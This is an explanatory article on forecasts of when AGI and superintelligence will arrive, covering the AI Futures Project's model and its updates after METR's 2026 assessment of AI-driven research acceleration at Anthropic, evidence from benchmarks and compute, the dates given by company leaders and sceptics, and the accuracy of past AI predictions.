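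1. **Automating coding.** Effective compute grows until it reaches the level needed for an Automated Coder (AC), at which point the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI already speeds up the engineers before then, so progress starts to accelerate during this stage.
2. **Automating research judgement.** Fast coders still need to know what to try. Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 large experiments a month and learns something useful from ten. If better choices raise that to 20, it learns twice as much with the same chips. The group calls this skill "research taste", and the model compares AI's taste with that of human researchers. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
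3. **Feedback on progress.** AI now does the research that produces better AI. As in the simple model with *r*, the pace picks up if improvements outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. TED-AI and superintelligence arrive during this stage.

The forecasters don't know the right values for the model's parameters, so each gives a range of plausible values and runs the model many times. Each run produces a date, and together the dates form a probability distribution. The forecasters then adjust this distribution for anything they think the model leaves out.

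Their dates have moved back and forth:

| Published | Event | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | | |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

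The dates are medians except in the last row. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project introduced the new model, whose forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the previous model's, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

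AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made its forecasts earlier again, partly because new models had stayed on METR's fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him when he used it. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. That change reflects his opinion of what the measurements mean, and it could easily have been larger or smaller.

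### Measuring how much AI helps

By August the group had become unhappy with time horizons for this reason. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift *minus one* grows exponentially. The time until an Automated Coder is then:

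$$t=d\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift *U* of 2, a doubling time *d* of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These estimates put the Automated Coder 5 × log₂(19) months away, or about 21 months, in May 2028.

The uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier to estimate than its horizon, but today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in an experiment in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, but they may well have overestimated how much their own tools help. With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 today implies that the Automated Coder will arrive in May 2029,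 and an uplift of 4 implies September 2027.

Lifland and colleagues also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue, and were encouraged that it gave similar dates to the methods based on horizons and uplift. I would expect some agreement anyway, because all three methods use the same model and differ only in how they estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

The three forecasters' medians in August were just over two years apart, but the forecasters disagreed far more about how likely a long delay was. Kokotajlo thought there was a 90 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed.

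### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Less than three months later, all of these forecasts changed in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

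The main published measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the score had been rising by about 15 points a year and rose by about 29 in the year from October 2025. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. The index has no natural unit, so the size of a point depends on how the analyst estimates the difficulty of each test. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it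 would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Something other than AI may have caused the faster progress. In May, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent jump might come from a single model, Mythos, and from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration now, but other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

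Outsiders cannot check either judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

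Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

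### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why METR's estimate implies that AI is helping researchers much more than twofold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to make up for the computing power, which grows no faster than before. Let *s* be the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and *m* the factor by which algorithmic progress must speed up for overall progress to double:

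$$(1-s)+s\,m=2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=1+\frac{1}{s}$$

*m* is 3 if algorithms accounted for half of past progress, and 2.5 if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of roughly 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and the number of experiments depends on chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. A company therefore needs four to nine times the labour to go two to three times as fast with the same chips. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold increase in labour, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

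The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. The square-root rule gives a sevenfold increase in labour when *m* is 2.7. The increase is fourfold if labour matters more, with an exponent of 0.7, and about 27-fold if it matters less, with an exponent of 0.3. The staff's own figure supports Cotra's choice, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

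### The November update

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's estimate into a forecast. They first separated AI's contribution from everything else, and concluded that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9. Adding 80 per cent of that increase, or 0.72, to the old rate of 1 gives about 1.7.

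This put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. It was also unlikely under the AI Futures Model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November less than a 4 per cent chance.

They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
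| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of software feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

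Two of the methods give two dates each. The research taste date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The index gives December if staff have reported their productivity gains accurately, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, which would mean the whole speed-up is recent.

The straight-line methods could give dates that are too late, because they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. Dates that rely on staff reports could be too early, because those reports may be too optimistic. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

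February 2027 is the earliest date and needs the most caution. Filtering runs is a standard way to update a model on new evidence, but here it discards more than 96 per cent of them, even in Kokotajlo's version. The remaining runs have unusual parameters, which typically already give AI the research taste of a median human researcher. If the model gave the observed speed-up a low probability because its structure is wrong, these runs may match that speed-up for the wrong reasons. Also requiring the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast later, because it implies slower growth since then.

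The agreement between the six estimates is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. METR's report influenced the overall forecast most. If METR's lower ratio of 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3, not 1.7.

The forecasters used these results to predict SAR in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and to estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. They could not determine why their model had been wrong.

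### Reactions to the update

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had already described METR's main finding as what "has been obviously happening".

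His complaint is fair, but there was a reason to wait. AI companies gain from sounding close to a breakthrough, and METR had seen internal data that other outsiders had not. More usefully, he points out that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can lead to very different dates, so a forecast that moves by a year or more in three months may move back as easily.

SAR depends most on research judgement, and the evidence about AI's research judgement is mixed. Epoch AI found that public models have weak research judgement, which fits poorly with the idea that AI's taste already matches a median researcher's. Anthropic's internal models may be better, and a laboratory can check many of its own results automatically, but outsiders can't easily verify either point.

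### Metaculus and Sentinel

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events. It scores forecasters for accuracy and combines their answers into a community forecast. It has two long-running questions about AGI, both of which require a single system to meet four conditions.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, using text, images and audio |
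| Knowledge or reasoning | Score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to | Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in MMLU, a set of exam questions |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
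| Acting in a world | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

Precise conditions make the questions possible to settle, but they can also delay an answer for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A model trained on much of the public internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could do the mathematics perfectly and still fail. A company may train its chatbot to admit that it is an AI, which would probably make it fail a Turing test. Somebody also has to run the tests.

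The model car requirement matters most for comparing dates, because TED-AI does not have to handle physical objects. If robotics lags behind, TED-AI could arrive years before Metaculus's "general" AI. Metaculus's AI could also arrive first, since a system could build the car and pass the exams without being better than top experts at anything. Benjamin Todd recorded that in December 2024 Metaculus users put the chance of a positive answer to this harder question at 25 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2031. That forecast came before nearly all the evidence in METR's report.

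Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, has also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). This is close to the AI Futures Project's new forecast, but the two shifts do not independently confirm each other, because forecasters read each other's work and the same METR report.

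## The arguments for an early and a late arrival

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expect AGI or superintelligence within a few years. Several prominent researchers doubt this, but some of them object more to the claim that today's methods will be enough than to the dates.

### The company leaders' dates

Demis Hassabis brought his forecast forward twice in 2026. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal* two to three. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, so his early date does not depend on an easy definition. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

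Dario Amodei forecasts the arrival of "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. He hopes a slowdown would provide "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", which suggests he thinks those levels are close.

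Sam Altman dislikes the term AGI and tends to forecast what comes after it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year or in 2027, and smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031. In March 2024 he had expected AI to be smarter than any human in 2025, so he has moved his forecast later, unlike Hassabis, who now expects an earlier date than he once did.

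### The sceptics' dates

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs because he thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He wants to build "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions, partly from video. In October 2024 he expected human-level AI to take several years, if not a decade. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models are a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

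Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel a month later that AGI was about a decade away. Early in 2026 he wrote that coding agents had hardly worked before December but had basically worked since. His comment reflected a large change in his view of agents but did not include a new date for AGI.

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable on their own and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. François Chollet also favours a hybrid, in which a neural network guides a search for short programs, but he expects AGI much sooner than Marcus does.

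| | Latest date | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Possibly 2027 or early 2028 | Powerful AI | In 2024 he said it could come as early as 2026 |
| Altman | About 2028 | Early superintelligence | |
| Hassabis | Late 2028 to late 2029 | All human cognitive abilities | Earlier, from "three to five years" in June |
| Musk | End of 2026, or 2027 | AI smarter than any human | Later, from 2025 |
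| Chollet | About 2030, or sooner | AI that learns any skill as efficiently as people | Earlier, from about ten years to five in 2025, and again in September 2026 |
| LeCun | By about 2034 (said in 2024) | Human-level AI | |
| Karpathy | About 2035 (said in 2025) | AI that does any economically valuable task | |
| Sutton | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 (said in 2015) | Human-level AI | |
| Marcus | Not in 2026 or 2027 (said in 2025) | AGI | |

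These dates overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests. Chollet's date is only a year or two after Hassabis's. LeCun dismisses warnings about AI taking over, but the date he gave is slightly earlier than the one implied by Hinton, who now mentions ten years with alarm.

### The premises of the early case

The case for an early arrival rests on four premises:

1. Computing power, algorithms and training data will keep improving.
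2. AI's abilities will keep rising as they do.
3. AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI.
4. Today's methods lack nothing essential that would take decades to discover.

Suppose someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so a person can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. But 41 per cent may be too low an estimate for the conclusion, because one premise can make up for another that is false. For example, if AI becomes good enough at research, it might discover whatever today's methods lack.

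### Computing power, algorithms and data

Better algorithms seem to have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so these far better models used at most about five times as many.

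Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he thinks progress may speed up further as AI takes over work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. But Anthropic said only that "most" of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Its very strongest models could have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion page on the forum LessWrong.

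Kaplan also published a measure of how well Anthropic's models predict text before they receive any further training. This *pretraining loss* is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where *N* is the number of tokens in a text that the model has not seen, and *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often quote the perplexity, *e*ᴸ. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

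Models can become much more capable without a lower loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Radar Digital attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore warns against using loss alone to set limits on AI development.

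Pretraining has not stalled either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. This is equivalent to perplexity falling by about 2 per cent a year, then by about 14 per cent. Improvement on general measures of ability has not sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

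The usual objection to this premise is that power, chips and money will run out. In April, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that supplies of power and chips would allow a single training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, or 2,000 times 10²⁶, so individual runs still have plenty of room to grow. But they compete with experiments and paying customers for the same chips.

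Money may be the tighter limit. A company that spends $100 billion a year on hardware and increases this 2.5-fold every year will be spending $3.9 trillion four years later, roughly the annual output of the United Kingdom. Growth at that rate has to slow by the early 2030s. But AI companies have earned more than expected. Todd notes that superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July. This spending limit is a reason to expect AGI either fairly soon or much later, because the yearly chance of a breakthrough should fall once investment stops growing so fast.

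Progress in algorithms may also depend on chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. He gives an example with invented numbers:

- In 2025 a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵.
- The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient.
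- If the company had used the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result. With a fixed supply of chips, the gain is therefore 2.5-fold.

Davidson considers this a small correction, but it reduces the measured progress by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. Whether automated research speeds up or slows down depends on *r*. The same reduction would lower *r* from about 1.39, the average used by Chan and colleagues, to about 1.06, so progress would still speed up, but only barely.

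### From inputs to ability

Measures of AI's ability have risen faster since 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 90 per cent faster from April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's o3 solved just over a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath in early 2025, according to Science News. Todd notes that the best score was 94 per cent by September 2026.

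Sceptics reply that gains on benchmarks do not carry over to real work. Science News reported suspicions that o3's score was partly due to OpenAI having funded FrontierMath and seen its data. Such access cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could have leaked. The broader objection that a high exam score guarantees little about practical work still has force, because no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

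Long projects are difficult partly because errors accumulate. An agent that succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete only 36 per cent of 50-step projects. If it succeeds at each step 99.5 per cent of the time, it will complete 78 per cent. Reliability on long work can therefore look poor for years and then improve quickly. But on loosely specified work, an agent often has to decide what the steps should be, and a lower error rate on known steps does not help with that.

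*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that people who say AI progress is stalling need a good scale as much as people who say it is exponential. A degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI has a unit like that. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent on a test in one year, 40 the next and 60 the year after. Progress is steady in percentage points. It is slowing down in ratios, because the score first doubled and then rose by half, but speeding up when measured by failures, which fell by a quarter and then by a third.

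### AI doing AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct comparison of AI and people at choosing experiments. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments, so the tested model cannot raise its score by being better at coding. Each attempt can use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours.

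Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best attempt became the human standard. The main score is:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach a given result}}{\text{computing time the model needs to reach it}}$$

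The multiplier is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it used experiments more efficiently than the best human on each task. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

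The same experiment also supports a later date. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, they found no acceleration, with the score doubling every 14.6 months throughout. If recent trends continued for a year, models would become 16 times as efficient, but the score for their final results would be only 1.8 times as high.

Models also did worse without a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts did not attempt this version, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done.

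None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent anything, so the result is not strong evidence that AI cannot invent. The people who made the best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check, which is a more telling weakness.

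The benchmark does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless put their trend into the AI Futures Model, in what they call a naive extrapolation, and the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace supports the premise too, but critics dispute how much of the change is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

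$$\text{software progress}\propto(\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research computing})^{0.45}$$

If AI makes a company's research labour four times as productive, progress is 2.1 times as fast with the same chips, and four times as fast if the company also buys four times as many chips for research. Tadepalli argues that higher productivity gives the company good reason to buy those chips. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, whereas METR guessed 80 per cent. METR had ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for experiments.

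The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page he opened in 2024. He observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, its faster pace could last without compounding.

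People can also easily overestimate how much research speeds up when coding gets faster. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work. METR's later figures imply a much larger effect.

### What today's methods may lack

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those surveyed, 76 per cent said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

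AI has since done much that many researchers thought was far away. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the recent progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". This progress does not refute the AAAI respondents, because the question was about scaling up *current* approaches, and Kaplan's data suggest that much of the progress came from changing them. Someone could have answered "very unlikely" in 2025 and still have expected AGI by 2030 through new methods. The survey is therefore better evidence of how researchers viewed the methods of 2025 than of when AGI will arrive.

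Sutton's and Karpathy's most persistent objection is that models stop learning once training ends. Saved notes and long context windows only partly make up for this. AGI could still arrive early if these workarounds improve until the difference no longer matters, or if automated researchers find a proper solution. The second possibility depends on AI producing new ideas, which TasteVal results have not yet shown it can do.

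Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that he saw difficulties but nothing insurmountable. He and LeCun agree that current systems have gaps, but they disagree on whether researchers can close them within a few years by building on language models.

Marcus's preferred approach has partly merged with the one he criticises. AlphaProof, for example, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combines a neural network with a symbolic proof-checker. Marcus can fairly count this in favour of hybrid systems, but it also counts against a late date, because the combination already exists.

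### Do company leaders forecast what suits them?

Leaders of AI companies have a motive to promise AGI soon, because the promise attracts investors, customers and staff. Hassabis expects AGI within three years but warns against hurried legislation, arguing that bad regulation is worse than none. Together, these views also suit his company in a subtler way, because it would have to obey the rules.

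One reply is that some AI leaders now ask for measures that would cost them money. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies joined the call. McCandlish says that Anthropic wants regulation to begin at 10²⁵ training operations instead of 10²⁶, which he thinks would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

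This weakens the charge but does not refute it. A company near the front can benefit from a slowdown that applies to everyone, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Outsiders cannot easily check how much revenue Anthropic has given up. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company, for example, needs investors to believe that language models will fall short.

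The motive is a reason to give little weight to a date that a leader gives without support, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is good. TasteVal's researchers do not work for the large AI companies, and METR took no payment for its investigation. Todd's comparison of past forecasts suggests that company leaders have recently been only a little too optimistic.

### Observations that would change the forecasts

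Several of these disputes depend on facts that will become clearer within a year or two.

| What to watch | Would favour an early date | Would favour a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic and OpenAI | A second acceleration | A steady pace after the first |
| Chips used for research | Faster progress without many more of them | Faster progress only as the supply grows |
| AI-designed experiments | Final results improve faster, with some new ideas | Models reach the same kind of result more cheaply |
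| Lasting learning | A model gets better at one job over months | A model still has to reread its notes |
| Long, loosely specified work | Models meet an ordinary employer's standard | Benchmark scores rise but employers still reject the work |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some of this information, including the share of AI research that AI does and how the company divides its computing power. The figures on computing power would help test Tadepalli's explanation. If AI's share of the work rose towards 100 per cent but progress did not speed up, the case for an early arrival would lose much of its support.

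Sceptics have named tests of their own. In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. His five tests included turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Of these two, only the cooking test still looks difficult.

Hassabis's test is harder to run. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls it the Einstein Test. Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Sceptics would find it hard to dismiss a success, but a failure would be weaker evidence because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models need for training.

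## How accurate past forecasts have been

Forecasts of benchmark scores or company revenue are easy to grade once their dates have passed, but forecasts of AGI are much harder. Most of the dates are still to come, and when one passes, people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated measurable progress, but over the past two years most of them underestimated it.

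### Early predictions

Some of the founders of AI research expected progress to come much sooner than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who worked with Allen Newell on some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than he had predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

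Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has claimed that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, were "basically predicting AGI or near-AGI" after a few months' work. That is a little unfair, since they promised only "a significant advance" on one or more problems over a summer. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite mistake and argued that AI had nearly reached its limit. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines both cases.

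Famous predictions are a poor guide to what most researchers thought. People who expect little progress for decades rarely write books about it. A survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie suggests that in the 1970s most of his colleagues did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. In a rough comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the dates from surveys were up to 23 years later than those from public statements by similar people.

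### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the suspicion that forecasters always predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. They took 95 dated predictions from a database going back to 1950 and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to check the prediction during the forecaster's career.

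They also tested a theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their database had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

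Armstrong then recounted the predictions by type of forecaster, this time with a wider band of 10 to 25 years:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

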